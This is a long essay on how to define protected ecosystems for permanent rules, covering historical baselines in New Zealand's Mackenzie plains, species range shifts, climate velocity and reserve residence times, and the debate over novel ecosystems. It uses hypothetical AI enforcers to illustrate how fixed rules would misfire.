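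In 1250, shortly before people settled New Zealand, conifer forest with some beech was widespread on the plains. It had grown back after earlier natural fires. In the fourteenth century people started fires, probably on a scale new to the forest, and grassland replaced most of it. The grassland recovered well from fire and helped later fires spread, which made it hard for trees to return. By 1750 tall snow tussocks dominated. In the nineteenth century farmers burned these repeatedly and brought in very large numbers of sheep, and rabbits followed. By about 1920 a shorter tussock had taken over much of the land. By 1975 this grassland had degraded and was full of non-native grasses and herbs.

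| Baseline | Main ecosystem on that date | Change in area since then | Possible rating in the district |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1250 | Natural forest | Loss of over 90% | Critically Endangered |
| 1750 | Tall tussock grassland | Large loss, not yet measured | Endangered |
| 1975 | Degraded short tussock grassland | Loss of about 22% | Below the threshold on area, perhaps Vulnerable on biological change |

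If assessors measured the forest's lost area from 1750, they would count it as unchanged and of no concern, because nearly all the destruction happened earlier. Hurst and colleagues call this outcome perverse, though their own vegetation history mentions some further shrinkage by 1880, so "unchanged" may be slightly too generous. Assessors using the Red List would still identify the problem, because the remaining fragments would almost certainly meet its criterion for small ranges under either date. An enforcing AI instructed only to prevent losses relative to 1750 would have no second criterion, so it would protect the fragments at their present size and never detect the earlier loss.

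The assessors had to estimate the grassland's area in both 1975 and 2025. They extended the 1990–2001 rate of loss backwards to get about 340,000 hectares for 1975. For 2025, they started from 303,700 hectares in 2008 and extended the 2001–2008 rate forwards to get about 266,500 hectares. The loss of 22% is below the Red List's 30% threshold. It includes only land that people converted, for instance to irrigated dairy pasture, and leaves out grassland that invading pines have covered. Changes among the plants and animals may justify a rating of Vulnerable anyway.

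These three ecosystems occupied much of the same land, so a rule can't bring them all back. For example, a charity that replanted conifer forest on the plains would be restoring an ecosystem under a 1250 baseline but destroying protected grassland under a 1975 one. An AI enforcing the 1975 baseline would have grounds to stop the charity, even though sheep, rabbits and repeated fires produced that grassland.

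Around 1350, soon after the great fires, short tussocks dominated the plains, and the tall grassland may have needed 200 years to form a closed cover. A fescue tussock that was one of the main plants in 1350 was also the main tussock in 1975. An ecologist who chose 1350 as the baseline could therefore regard the 1975 grassland, without its non-native plants, as fairly close to the historical state, and the tall grassland of 1750 as a departure from it.

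### The reasons behind 1750 and 1250

The year 1750 comes from the Red List guidelines, in which Keith and colleagues call it a "notional reference date" that represents the start of industrialisation, when pressure on ecosystems increased substantially. They acknowledge that industrialisation began at different times in different countries, but recommend a single year so that assessments are consistent. Consistency is a good reason for a global list to use 1750, but not a reason to think that the Mackenzie plains were in better or more natural condition then than in 1250.

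A 1250 baseline is useful because it describes New Zealand without direct human influence, at a time recent enough for scientists to reconstruct from fossils and models of where species can live. Several earlier New Zealand assessments used it, but nobody could fully restore the ecosystems of 1250 because some of their animals are extinct. A baseline from before people arrived also suits other islands that people reached late, such as Iceland and Mauritius, but it suits most continents poorly because it would date from the last ice age or earlier. *Getting ahead of climate change for ecological adaptation and resilience* (Moore and Schindler, 2022) reports that at the coldest stage of that ice age, the sea was about 120 metres lower and ice covered a quarter of the land. People were already living in Europe and Australia by then.

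People also disagree about whether a baseline should include humans. In te ao Māori, the Māori worldview, people are part of ecosystems. Hurst and colleagues give the example of the kererū, a native pigeon. An ecologist might judge its decline by how well the remaining birds spread tree seeds, while a threshold based on Māori knowledge might use the birds' body condition and whether the harvest can sustain people. Under a baseline without humans, the harvest would be a disturbance.

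### What pollen shows about an original state

One could hope that an older record would reveal a stable state from which all later ones departed. Fossil pollen is the best place to look for it on land. Pollen settles in lake mud year after year, and researchers count the grains of each plant type in a dated layer. To find out whether a similar plant community exists today, they compare the layer with modern samples, often using the squared-chord distance:

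distance = sum over all plant types of (√p − √q)²

Here p is a plant type's share of the pollen in the fossil sample and q is its share in the modern one. The distance is 0 for identical samples and 2 for samples with no plant type in common.

In an invented example, a fossil layer contains 40% spruce pollen, 20% ash and 40% sedge. The closest modern sample, from a spruce bog, contains 80% spruce and 20% sedge, which gives a distance of 0.30. A researcher who accepts matches up to 0.4 will conclude that the fossil community resembles the bog, while one who accepts matches only up to 0.2 will conclude that it has no modern counterpart. The cut-off is a judgement, much like the collapse values in a Red List assessment.

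Some results are clear enough to hold under different cut-offs. In a 2007 review, John Williams and Stephen Jackson described plant communities that were widespread in North America towards the end of the last ice age but have no modern counterparts. These included combinations of spruce, ash and hornbeam in what is now the Midwest. Williams and Jackson linked the communities to climates that have also disappeared, in which summer and winter differed more than they do now. In 2009, Jacquelyn Gill and colleagues added another possible cause. In a core from an Indiana lake, spores of a fungus that grows on the dung of large plant-eaters became scarce before the unusual plant mixtures appeared. The loss of animals such as mastodons may therefore have allowed trees they had eaten to grow.

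Researchers can often identify a pollen grain only to its genus. A lake also collects pollen from all the surrounding vegetation, so an unusual mixture could come from two ordinary woods on opposite shores. That explanation is less plausible when similar mixtures appear at many lakes in the same period.

If Williams and Jackson are right, many plant communities that people now regard as original are fairly recent combinations. Moore and Schindler report that most of the world's vegetation has changed greatly in composition and structure over the past 20,000 years. As recently as about 1,500 years ago, flowering herbs replaced birch and pine as the dominant plants at one site in Siberia. Over just 30 years, a kelp forest off California alternated between mostly brown algae and mostly corals and anemones. The older record therefore contains no single state that rule-makers could call original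 without further argument.

Ecosystems have always changed, but that doesn't mean one more change, such as a new development, does no harm. Moore and Schindler point out that the climate is changing unusually fast, towards temperatures the Earth has not had for more than 100,000 years, while people are also clearing forests and driving species extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the background rate. The pollen record does weaken the claim that a forest deserves protection because it has always been there. People can still want to keep a forest because they love it or because rare birds nest in it, and a rule based on such a reason doesn't depend on the forest's age.

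### Ranges and moving baselines

Instead of a single date, drafters could use a historical range of variation, the range of conditions an ecosystem went through over some past period. Suppose a sediment core from the pine plateau shows that fires and regrowth kept moving the tree cover between 55% and 85% over the past 1,000 years. A fire that reduced the cover from 80% to 60% would then be normal, and the enforcer would not intervene. Managers who try to remove natural variation can make an ecosystem more fragile, as when they put out every small fire until a catastrophic one comes. C. S. Holling and Gary Meffe described this mistake in 1996, and Moore and Schindler take it up. An AI that held the plateau at exactly its 2030 cover could make the same mistake, which using a historical range avoids.

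Unlike a single date, a historical range could also allow a logging company to cut tree cover from 80% to 60% and argue that the result is within the range, so the rule would have to consider who or what removed the trees. The rule would also have to name a period. In the Mackenzie District, the range for the years 800 to 1250 includes a changing mixture of forest and tall tussock. Extending the period to 2025 adds dairy pasture. Someone would then have to exclude the pasture as unnatural and decide whether to exclude the grasslands that followed the fourteenth-century fires as well.

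Another option is a rolling baseline, such as the Red List's 50-year periods. Used alone, a rolling period could write shifting baseline syndrome into law. Suppose a forest type loses 29% of its remaining area every 50 years. The loss never reaches the 30% threshold, but after 300 years only 13% of the forest is left. A fixed date prevents this by adding up the small losses, even if nobody could restore the forest to its state at that date. The Red List's thresholds for losses since 1750 are higher, at 50%, 70% and 90%, but if the forest's decline began in 1750, it would pass the lowest of these after about a century.

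A baseline can also change with the climate rather than on a fixed schedule. The enforcer would then compare the plateau with an undamaged forest in the same present-day climate. Suppose pines covered 80% of the plateau in 2030 and cover 40% in 2120. If similar, unlogged forests with equally mild winters have 50% cover, the climate can explain 30 of the 40 lost percentage points, and only the other 10 need another explanation. This would help the enforcer of the pine statute tell slow logging from natural deaths.

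If no undamaged forest has the plateau's new climate, the enforcer needs a model to produce the 50% figure, and models of how species respond to warming have a mixed record. Moore and Schindler cite a study of European birds in which, for 90% of species, the observed changes in distribution differed markedly from the predictions. Anyone who wanted the timber would have a reason to argue for a model that predicted fewer pines. The model could also come to predict no pines at all, so the drafters need to specify in advance what the enforcer should protect in that case.

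### What perfect memory would fix

An enforcing AI that kept every survey would be largely free of shifting baseline syndrome. It could compare the plateau of 2230 with the plateau of 2030 tree by tree, without relying on what anyone remembered or passed on. This would be an improvement. In Imperial College London's account of the bird study, one of its researchers warns that time can distort individual and collective memories, and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

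But the AI would have data only from when somebody began recording. Hurst and colleagues note that no maps existed of the past or present extent of oyster reefs in southern and eastern Australia. Researchers had to use first-person accounts, place names, fisheries reports, sediment cores and the shell heaps that Aboriginal people left behind. Few of these sources showed how large a reef had been, so the researchers could only check whether each known reef still existed. Such work can overturn assumptions about an ecosystem's health. *Overcoming Shifting Baselines* (2025) found that young snapper in New Zealand had shifted from estuaries to saltier water, although people had regarded the estuary nurseries as healthy. An AI could probably search old sources faster than people can, but the gaps in those sources would remain.

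Good records don't settle which date to use as the baseline either. Historical records for the Dogger Bank in the North Sea describe large ecological changes since the early nineteenth century. Yet the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee used data from the previous ten years when it set restoration objectives for the protected area in 2012, according to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* (2025). An AI with all the records would still have to choose among dates, and it would have far more of them. More data about each date wouldn't determine whether the Mackenzie plains ought to be forest or grassland.

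Even if the enforcer's baseline doesn't shift, the baselines of the people who can revise the rule may. By 2130, every member of the assembly that governs the pine plateau will have grown up with oaks there. The AI could show them the surveys from 2030, but Soga and Gaston caution that information about the past often has limited and short-lived effects on people. The members might find the surveys interesting and still vote to protect the forest they grew up with.

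## What field surveys and climate models show about fixed boundaries

Under a definition by place, the reserve's boundary will still be where surveyors drew it in 2030, however the assembly of 2130 votes. *Racing against change* recounts that in the 1980s Robert Peters and Joan Darling expected species' ranges to start moving while reserve boundaries stayed fixed. They also thought many species would spread too slowly to keep up with the climate. Ecologists have since measured tens of thousands of range shifts, so they can now check much of this.

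### How fast species are moving

I-Ching Chen and colleagues published the best-known early estimate in 2011, from just over 2,000 records of species' movements. Later syntheses are much larger. *Species better track climate warming in the oceans than on land* (Lenoir, Bertrand and colleagues, 2020) drew on 258 studies, and *Climate change and the global redistribution of biodiversity* (Rubenstein, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2023) drew on 315.

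| Synthesis | Sample | Average shift towards the poles, per decade | Average shift uphill, per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Just over 2,000 shifts | 17.6 km | 12.2 m |
| Lenoir and colleagues | 30,534 shifts, 12,415 species | 11.1 km on land, 59.2 km at sea | 17.8 m |
| Rubenstein and colleagues | 32,632 estimates, 12,009 species | 11.8 km | 9 m |

The 11.1 km on land is weaker evidence than it looks because it averages groups that moved at very different speeds, some of them towards the equator, and Lenoir and colleagues couldn't distinguish it statistically from zero. Sea creatures moved more than five times as fast, probably because they live closer to the hottest temperatures they can bear and meet fewer barriers. On land, species in heavily farmed or built-up regions tended to move in the opposite direction to the shifting climate, most likely because people had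 destroyed the habitat on the cooler side of their range and the species died out there first.

The newest dataset merges the two large ones and contains 31,760 shifts of 12,912 species (Comte, Lenoir and Grenouillet, 2025, *Global redistribution of biodiversity*). *BioShifts v2 and BioShiftR* (Lawlor, Oliviera and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes it easier to analyse. Still, only 0.6% of described species have a documented range shift, according to *BioShifts* (Lenoir, 2025). *Mechanisms, detection and impacts of species redistributions under climate change* (Lawlor, Comte and colleagues, 2024) reports that 84% of the shifts in an earlier version of the dataset were of arthropods (such as insects), plants or birds in Europe or North America.

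Many species don't move as predicted. Only 46.6% of the observations that Rubenstein and colleagues collected showed a shift towards a pole, uphill or into deeper water. Lawlor and colleagues found 59% moving in the direction of local temperature change, 35% moving the opposite way and 6% not moving. The two reviews use many of the same studies, and much of the difference probably comes from how they counted. Rubenstein and colleagues treated a movement too small to be statistically significant as no movement, while Lawlor and colleagues counted any change in position. Lawlor and colleagues' use of local temperatures matters less to the difference, because local temperature change ran against the global pattern in only about 5% of the areas where researchers had studied shifts in latitude and 2% of the areas where they had studied shifts in elevation.

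So between 40% and 50% of observations contradict the simple theory. Some of this mismatch is measurement error. Lawlor and colleagues also suggest that rainfall, fragmented habitat, cool pockets in the landscape and other species can override the effect of average temperature.

### Why communities come apart

The edges of a single range can move at very different speeds. In Rubenstein and colleagues' data, the edge on the polar side advanced by 19.7 km per decade, while the edge on the equatorial side retreated by only 0.5 km. Over 50 years, a range that moved at these speeds would gain almost 100 km at the front and lose 2.5 km at the back. A reserve would therefore receive newcomers long before it lost its old residents. (The gap may be exaggerated, because surveyors notice an arrival more easily than the death of the last individual.)

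How fast a species can shift its range depends partly on other species. Suppose the climate suitable for a butterfly moves 100 km north in 50 years, but the shrub its caterpillars eat spreads only 10 km. The butterfly can colonise only those 10 km, however well it flies. A plant that leaves its insect enemies behind, on the other hand, may spread faster than expected from temperature alone. *Counterintuitive Range Shifts May Be Explained by Climate Induced Changes* argues that such effects could explain some of the cases where species lag behind the climate or move in the wrong direction.

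The same species can shift its range at different speeds or in different directions in different places. *Inconsistent Range Shifts within Species Highlight Idiosyncratic Responses to Climate Warming* compared 273 species in two or three areas each, and in half of the paired comparisons the species responded differently in the two areas. Genetic diversity also seems to affect range shifts. Oliveira, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic Diversity Impacts Climate‐Induced Species Range Shifts*, analysed 1,888 species and found that those with more genetic diversity retreated less at the warm edge of their range under rapid warming and advanced faster at the cold edge under moderate warming.

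An enforcing AI could in principle model all this. But when Comte and colleagues compared models with surveys of 3,552 species in the same areas and years, the models got the direction right for 73% of shifts at sea and 54% on land, when chance alone would give about 50%. The observed shifts were also two to four times faster than the modelled ones. The models did better where people had monitored a limited area for a long time and where habitats were well connected. A well-studied reserve might therefore get useful forecasts, but it would be unwise to write them into a permanent statute.

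Not every species must leave a protected area as the climate warms. Fredston, Tingley and colleagues point out in *Reimagining species on the move across space and time* that animals can also breed earlier in the year or use cooler spots nearby. In lowland forests, moving one metre up or down can change the temperature as much as moving hundreds of kilometres north or south, so a frog that moves a little further down a tree may keep its old climate without crossing any boundary. *Widespread slowdown in short-term species turnover despite accelerating climate change* reports that, even as warming has accelerated, species in many places have been replacing one another more slowly over short periods.

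### How long a reserve keeps its climate

For a rough idea of what a fixed boundary is up against, planners use climate velocity, the speed at which a point would have to move across the map to stay in the same climate. Scott Loarie and colleagues introduced a simple way to calculate it in 2009:

climate velocity = warming per year ÷ temperature difference per kilometre

Dividing the width of a reserve by this speed gives its residence time, which is roughly how many years pass before its present climate has moved out of it:

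residence time = width of the reserve ÷ climate velocity

Suppose the pine plateau is flat and 20 km wide, it warms by 0.03°C a year, and the land gets 0.01°C cooler with each kilometre north. The climate velocity is then 0.03 ÷ 0.01, or 3 km a year, and the residence time is 20 ÷ 3, or just under seven years. By 2080, the plateau's 2030 climate would be 150 km north, about where birds had carried the pine seed.

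The pines didn't stop reproducing after seven years, though. Residence time measures how long an exact climate persists, but most species tolerate a range of climates. If the hill pine can germinate in winters up to 1.5°C warmer than those of 2030, it could keep germinating for 50 years at a warming rate of 0.03°C a year. A short residence time means that conditions are changing quickly, but it can't be used to date the loss of any species.

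A reserve of the same width could instead lie on a mountain that rises steadily by 100 metres per kilometre to a summit in the middle of the reserve. Air cools by about 6°C for each 1,000 metres of height, so the temperature falls by 0.6°C per kilometre towards the summit. With the same warming, the climate velocity is only 0.05 km a year, and the formula gives a residence time of 400 years.

That figure is too high because it uses the full width of the reserve, and species can climb only as far as the summit. The climate in this example moves uphill by 5 metres a year, so it would take 200 years to get from the foot of the mountain to the summit, 1,000 metres up. A plant that starts 300 metres below the summit would have no higher ground left after 60 years. Species would also have less land as they climbed. On a cone-shaped mountain, the land above half its height covers only a quarter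 of the area of the base. Mountain species may even climb too slowly to keep up with the climate, since Lenoir and colleagues report an average climb of under 2 metres a year.

Loarie and colleagues estimated that the velocity of climate change would average 0.42 km a year globally in the twenty-first century under an intermediate emissions scenario. The figure was 0.08 km for tropical and subtropical conifer forests, which mostly grow on mountains, and 1.26 km for flooded grasslands. At the average speed, the climate would take about 48 years to cross a reserve 20 km wide (its residence time), compared with 250 years in those forests and 16 years in the grasslands. Only 8% of the world's protected areas had residence times longer than a century.

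Cimatti, Mezzanotte and colleagues (2025) found much shorter residence times for Europe in *The Accelerating Exposure of European Protected Areas to Climate Change*. They mapped temperature and rainfall at a resolution of 1 km and compared 1981–2010 with projections for 2041–2070 from three climate models. They treated each protected area as a circle to get its width, so an area of 314 km² counts as 20 km wide. The mean residence time was 25.5 years under low emissions, 12.2 under high emissions and 8.0 under very high emissions. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 2009 ones, partly because the European team included rainfall.

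Flat and mountainous land differed as much as the worked example would suggest. Residence times varied by up to twentyfold between regions. They were longest in the Arctic and the Alps and shortest in the northern forests and on the plains of Hungary and the steppe, where the median was under five years even with low emissions. One Hungarian protected area had a climate velocity of 17 km a year under very high emissions. At that speed, a climate crosses a 20 km reserve in 14 months, though the reserve's birds would not necessarily be gone by then.

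Extreme values like this call for some caution. The formula divides by the temperature difference per kilometre, and on very flat ground that difference gets close to zero, so the velocity approaches infinity. Moinat, Gaponenko and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing ecological relevance of climate velocity indices*, tested the formula against recorded movements of North American birds and of marine species. An alternative method, which tracks how whole temperature patterns deform, matched the movements better. Under both methods the climate moved faster than the species did. (This doesn't contradict the finding that species outran their models. The models estimate where a particular species could live, whereas climate velocity follows a temperature line over the ground.)

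Places with low velocity can still change a lot. The Alpine and Mediterranean regions had some of the lowest velocities in Europe, yet their local climates changed the most relative to normal year-to-year variation. A mountain plant species may find its old climate a short distance uphill, but it still has to move there. Cimatti and colleagues found that 61% of protected areas overlapped places with high velocity or a large local change, and that fewer than 3% were in places where both were low. Protected areas fared about the same as similar unprotected land, so governments had apparently chosen them without much regard to the future climate.

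### Shifting ecoregions

Climate velocity treats a reserve as an isolated patch. To assess the whole network, a group of ecologists projected in 2021 which ecoregion's climate each place on land would have once the world was 2°C warmer than before industrialisation. An ecoregion is a large area with a characteristic set of species and habitats. They divided the land into cells about 4 km wide and described each cell's climate by its winter cold, its summer heat, the water its plants use and the water they lack. For each cell, they found the 100 places within 2,000 km whose 1961–1990 climate was most like the cell's future climate. The cell's projected ecoregion was the one that contained most of these places.

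About 54% of land ended up with the climate of a different ecoregion, and 22% with that of a different biome, such as grassland instead of forest. Inside protected areas, the shares were 58% and 21%. About 4% of land had no match within 2,000 km, so the method couldn't classify it.

These results are a problem for any rule that requires protecting a fixed share of each ecoregion. At the time of the analysis, 128 ecoregions had at least 30% of their area under protection. With 2°C of warming, they would lose 16% of that protected area on average, and about a quarter of them would fall below 30%, even if nobody moved a boundary or felled a tree. Another 56 ecoregions would have no place with a matching climate. An enforcing AI that measured compliance this way would report breaches for which nobody was responsible. It would also report gains that no conservation work had produced, for instance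 in tropical dry forests, whose climate would spread into existing reserves. These losses and gains are not visible in the global average, which rises only from 15.4% to 16.1%.

Protection can't be limited to land that is expected to keep its ecoregion, because there isn't enough of it. In 87% of ecoregions, there is too little unprotected land that is both fairly undisturbed and climatically stable to meet the target, so a larger network would have to include places that are going to change.

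The analysis predicts changes in climate, and vegetation may change much later. It assumes that plants and animals are in balance with the climate, which is doubtful for trees that live for centuries. Species within an ecoregion will also respond in different ways, so cells that take on an ecoregion's climate won't necessarily gain its community of species. The safest conclusion is that over half of the world's protected land will come under pressure to become a different kind of ecosystem, but nobody can yet forecast well how fast that will happen.

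### Joshua Tree without Joshua trees

Joshua Tree National Park in southern California may lose nearly all of the tall, branching yuccas it is named after. A 2019 study by Lynn Sweet and colleagues combined climate projections with field records of the trees. In the best case, with strong cuts in emissions, about 19% of the trees' habitat in the park would remain suitable after 2070. In the worst case, 0.02% would. Volunteers helped survey thousands of trees. Young trees were more common in the cooler, wetter places where the model predicted the species would survive, which makes the forecast more credible than a model alone would be.

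Like the hill pines, adult Joshua trees can outlive the climate their seedlings need. It is difficult for the species to move because rodents carry its seeds only short distances, and the small moths it depends on for pollination would have to move with it.

A definition by place would still protect the park after the last Joshua tree died. It would still be illegal to build a housing estate on its roughly 3,200 km² of desert, and the granite boulders, the bighorn sheep and whatever plants replaced the trees would still be there. Under a rule that protected "the Joshua tree forest", an enforcing AI would have almost nothing left to protect. But many people would feel that the park had failed if it kept its boundary and lost its trees, and a definition by place doesn't account for that loss.

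Managers can help the Joshua tree without changing the park's boundaries. Fires fuelled by non-native grasses kill many Joshua trees, so managers can clear the grasses around the places where seedlings still survive. An AI that only watched for trespassers at the boundary would miss this, so it would also need a duty of care inside the park.

### What a fixed boundary still does

Species that leave one reserve often settle in another. In 2012 Chris Thomas and colleagues examined where British species settled as their ranges expanded. Seven well-recorded bird and butterfly species colonised protected areas about four times as often as expected from the share of the landscape that was protected. Records of 256 other invertebrate species were less thorough, but 98% of those species were also disproportionately associated with protected areas in the newly colonised parts of their ranges.

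Reserves tend to contain good habitat in the first place, so this doesn't prove that legal protection made the difference. But an arriving butterfly needs unploughed heath or wetland, however it survived, and in a heavily farmed country such patches survive mainly in protected areas. Abolishing a reserve because its original species had gone would be a mistake, since it may by then be the best available site for others. Cimatti and colleagues expect protected areas to serve as stepping stones for such species, though they are less hopeful about small reserves on farmed plains, where climate zones move fastest and the next patch of habitat may be far away.

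The ecoregion analysis projects that large parts of Yellowstone, Glacier, Banff and Jasper national parks in the Rocky Mountains will keep a climate that suits their present ecoregions until about the middle of the century. These areas form stepping stones in a rough line from south to north, separated by land that is likely to change. Fixed boundaries could work quite well there if species can cross the gaps.

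Size also helps, and the preserves in *AI 2040* would be extremely large. If they covered 99% of the world, hardly any land species could leave them by moving north. A preserve 3,000 km across, with a climate velocity of 3 km a year, has a residence time of 1,000 years. The young pines on the northern hills would be as safe as the old ones on the plateau. The fixed outer boundary would largely stop being a problem, and the main difficulty would be fixed rules for places inside the preserves, such as a rule that Yosemite must keep looking like Yosemite.

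Defining an ecosystem by place does better on the four tests than its critics might expect. The land stays where it is, except on eroding coasts, and the boundary can be checked by satellite. Whether the definition forbids destruction depends on how the drafters describe the forbidden acts. A rule that "nobody may fell the pines" has no effect once the pines are gone, but "nobody may mine, plough, build or clear the natural vegetation" also protects any oaks that replace them.

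The one serious failure of defining an ecosystem by place is that it does nothing for species that have moved to unprotected land. More reserves would help those species. Boundaries that an enforcer recalculates from data might also help, as might having people move the species. A government could adopt any of these measures and keep the old boundary.

### Protecting the stage

One way to choose sites for new reserves is the Canadian textbook's idea of protecting arenas instead of actors, better known as "conserving nature's stage". It calls for a network that includes many kinds of rock, soil, slope and elevation. The reasoning is that different settings suit different species, and will still do so when the species change. A varied site also offers more places to escape the heat. In Europe, a plant on a hot south-facing slope may only need to spread to the north side of the hill.

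Mark Anderson and Charles Ferree provided the best-known evidence in 2010. They compared 14 US states and three Canadian provinces and found that four factors accounted for about 94% of the differences in the number of species: the variety of rock types, the amount of lime-rich bedrock, the range of elevation and the latitude. But they had only 17 regions and tried all the combinations of 23 possible factors, so they could easily have found a close fit by chance. Latitude is also hard to separate from climate. In their more convincing second test, 40% of 885 rare species each occurred on only one type of geology, so a network that left out a species' type would have missed that species.

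In 2015, Paul Beier and colleagues reviewed 622 tests of whether selecting sites by physical setting, without species data, captures more species than selecting them at random. Selection by physical features, which in some tests included climate, beat random selection in 43% of them. The average improvement was about 8%, or 21% for plants, which probably benefit more because they root in the soil. Some methods did considerably better, but the overall advantage is modest, so good species surveys are still worth using where they exist.

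These tests also measure how well the stage represents today's species. The proposal is about the species that will live there in 100 or 300 years, which nobody can test yet. It's plausible that limestone will still support different plants from granite in 2300. But a species can use a suitable setting only if it can reach it, and a protected network could still consist of patches isolated by farmland, however varied its geology.

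Physical setting seems worth using alongside other information when choosing sites. Governments have often put reserves on steep or infertile land that farmers didn't want, and a map of physical settings shows which fertile lowlands lack reserves.

The physical landscape is much weaker as a definition of what is protected, because granite survives the building of a car park as well as it survives climate change. An enforcing AI could measure the shape of the land to within centimetres and would detect a quarry immediately, but it would have no grounds to stop a company from felling the forest and grazing cattle on the same slopes. Soil is a partial exception, since ploughing and erosion damage it, so a rule that protected soil as well as rock would stop some farming. To stop the rest, the drafters would have to require that wild plants and animals live on the land. The AI would then need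 to know what counts as wild on a plateau where every species has arrived since 2030.

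## What maps of ecological novelty show about novel ecosystems

Heger, Bernard-Verdier and colleagues (2019), in *Towards an Integrative, Eco-Evolutionary Understanding of Ecological Novelty*, distinguish two senses of "wild". It can describe land that is still as it was before people changed it much, or land that nobody designed or maintains. An overgrown plot of waste ground in Berlin and a plateau full of newly arrived species are wild only in the second sense. Many ecologists would call such places novel ecosystems if human influence has made them unlike any ecosystem of the past and the change is hard or impossible to reverse. Ecologists have argued for about 20 years over whether to accept novel ecosystems. A permanent rule has to take a position, because global maps suggest that over half of the world's land already has the conditions that could produce them.

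### The point of no return

The term "novel ecosystem" first appeared in a peer-reviewed article in 1997, a modelling study of Arctic Alaska, according to the British Ecological Society's *Novel ecosystems: the new normal?* It spread after *Novel ecosystems* (Hobbs, Arico and colleagues, 2006) considered how people should manage such places. In 2009 Richard Hobbs, Eric Higgs and James Harris argued that novel ecosystems could be legitimate management targets because they were likely to persist under the conditions that had produced them.

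Hobbs and co-authors sorted ecosystems into three states. A historical ecosystem is still in its former condition. A hybrid one has changed, but would go back if people stopped the damage or restored the site. A novel one has crossed a threshold and can't go back. A 2013 definition also requires a novel ecosystem to organise itself "without intensive human management", so a maize field doesn't qualify, but scrub that grows there after farming stops might.

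The British Ecological Society gives an example from the Chihuahuan Desert in New Mexico. Overgrazing and soil loss weakened the native grasses, and Lehmann lovegrass from South Africa took over. Eradicating it is impractical because the soil is full of its seeds, and the native grasses have difficulty re-establishing. Managers often accept the lovegrass as a novel ecosystem. It holds the soil very well but makes poor forage.

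But "impractical" is weaker than "impossible", and much of the dispute is about the difference.

Murcia, Aronson and colleagues (2014), in *A critique of the 'novel ecosystem' concept*, argued that no explicit, irreversible thresholds separate novel ecosystems from hybrid or historical ones, and that policymakers had adopted the idea before scientists tested it. The objection about thresholds is hard to answer because a failed restoration shows only that one method failed. Murcia and colleagues also objected to mixing financial and cultural limits with ecological ones. *Novel ecosystems and policy-making* replies that people's values influence how an ecosystem develops, so social and ecological limits are difficult to separate.

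That reply is reasonable for a restoration project with a budget, but in a permanent rule it would make the category unstable. Suppose that in 2040 clearing the lovegrass costs more than anyone will pay, but by 2090 robots can cheaply sift its seeds out of the soil. If the threshold depends on cost, the grassland would stop being a novel ecosystem even though it hadn't changed. An enforcing AI with enough resources might conclude that hardly anything is novel. Even the change to the pine plateau isn't strictly irreversible, since someone could chill pine seeds in a refrigerator and plant the seedlings every year, forever.

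The other main objection is that the label encourages policymakers to see restoration as futile. In Ensia's *Novel ecosystems are a Trojan horse for conservation*, Daniel Simberloff and co-authors argued that this belief is often wrong and warned that it will make policymakers more willing to allow damaging projects.

Hobbs, Higgs and Harris (2014) accused Murcia's team of misrepresenting the concept and using evidence selectively. An invasion ecologist who had published with people on both sides called the outright condemnation shortsighted in Ensia's *Conservation is complicated and all approaches need to be on the table* (2015). The British Ecological Society's article, which Harris co-wrote, gives a more substantial answer. It notes that people had accused ecological restoration two decades earlier of excusing degradation, and that nobody appears to be using novel ecosystems as an excuse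 for it.

This is only mildly reassuring, because developers currently gain little by calling a site novel. A statute that exempted novel ecosystems from protection would give them a reason to do so.

Still, refusing to accept that a site has changed permanently also causes problems. In Brazil, wetlands called várzeas have formed in rainy areas where farms replaced tropical forest and nobody controlled the erosion. They have few plant species, but they filter water for people downstream. Officials sometimes require farmers to "restore" them by planting trees, which never survive.

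The critics seem to have been mostly right about the threshold. A chapter in the defenders' own book, *Characterizing Novel Ecosystems* (2013), described methods for measuring novelty as "a work in progress". *A biogeographic–macroecological perspective on the rising novelty of the biosphere* (2024) argues that a threshold needs further thought when the climate and other drivers keep changing. More recent work on measurement mostly avoids the problem by leaving irreversibility out.

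### Scoring a community against a reference set

Radeloff and colleagues (2015), in *The rise of novelty in ecosystems*, defined novelty as the degree to which a system differs from a baseline, so an ecosystem can be slightly or very novel. Staples, Blois and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for Measuring Ecological Novelty*, turned this into a general procedure for measuring novelty. They treat novelty as separate from irreversibility and from judgements of whether an ecosystem is good or bad, and accept that it can arise without people.

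The analyst chooses a target, which is the community to score, and a reference set of communities to compare it with. The analyst also decides what to record about each community, such as the share of each species, and how to measure the difference between two communities. The score is usually the smallest difference found:

novelty = smallest difference between the target and any member of the reference set

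A common measure is the Bray–Curtis dissimilarity. For shares that add up to 1, it is:

difference = ½ × sum over all species of |p − q|

Here p is a species' share of the target community and q is its share of the reference community. The result is 0 if the two communities are identical and 1 if they have no species in common.

Suppose that in 2130 the trees on the plateau are 20% pine, 50% oak and 30% birch. An ecologist has three older surveys to compare them with.

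| Reference community | Pine | Oak | Birch | Difference from the plateau in 2130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plateau in 2030 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.60 |
| A nearby valley in 2030 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| An oak wood far to the south in 2030 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.10 |

If the reference set contains only the plateau's own past, the novelty score is 0.60. Adding the valley lowers it to 0.50, and adding the southern wood lowers it to 0.10. With a cut-off of 0.3, the forest is novel under the first two reference sets but not the third.

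Adding a community to the reference set can never raise the score, because the smallest difference can only fall or stay the same. People could therefore push an enforcer to treat the forest as novel by arguing for a small reference set, or push it the other way by finding more surveys to add. If the set also includes present-day sites, repeated damage can come to look normal. The first pasture cleared from a forest would score high, but the hundredth would score low because it would closely match the other 99.

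The novelty score also depends on how finely the trees are classified. Suppose a botanist finds that the oaks on the plateau and the oaks in the south belong to different species. The difference between the two woods rises from 0.10 to 0.60, the valley becomes the closest match, and the novelty score goes back up to 0.50, even though the trees themselves have not changed.

Staples and colleagues found similar effects in real data. They used pollen from 99 sites in the Midwest of the United States, averaged over the years 1000–1500 and 1500–2000, and scored each site in four ways:

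- its older sample against all the newer ones
- its newer sample against all the older ones
- its older sample against the other older ones
- its newer sample against the other newer ones

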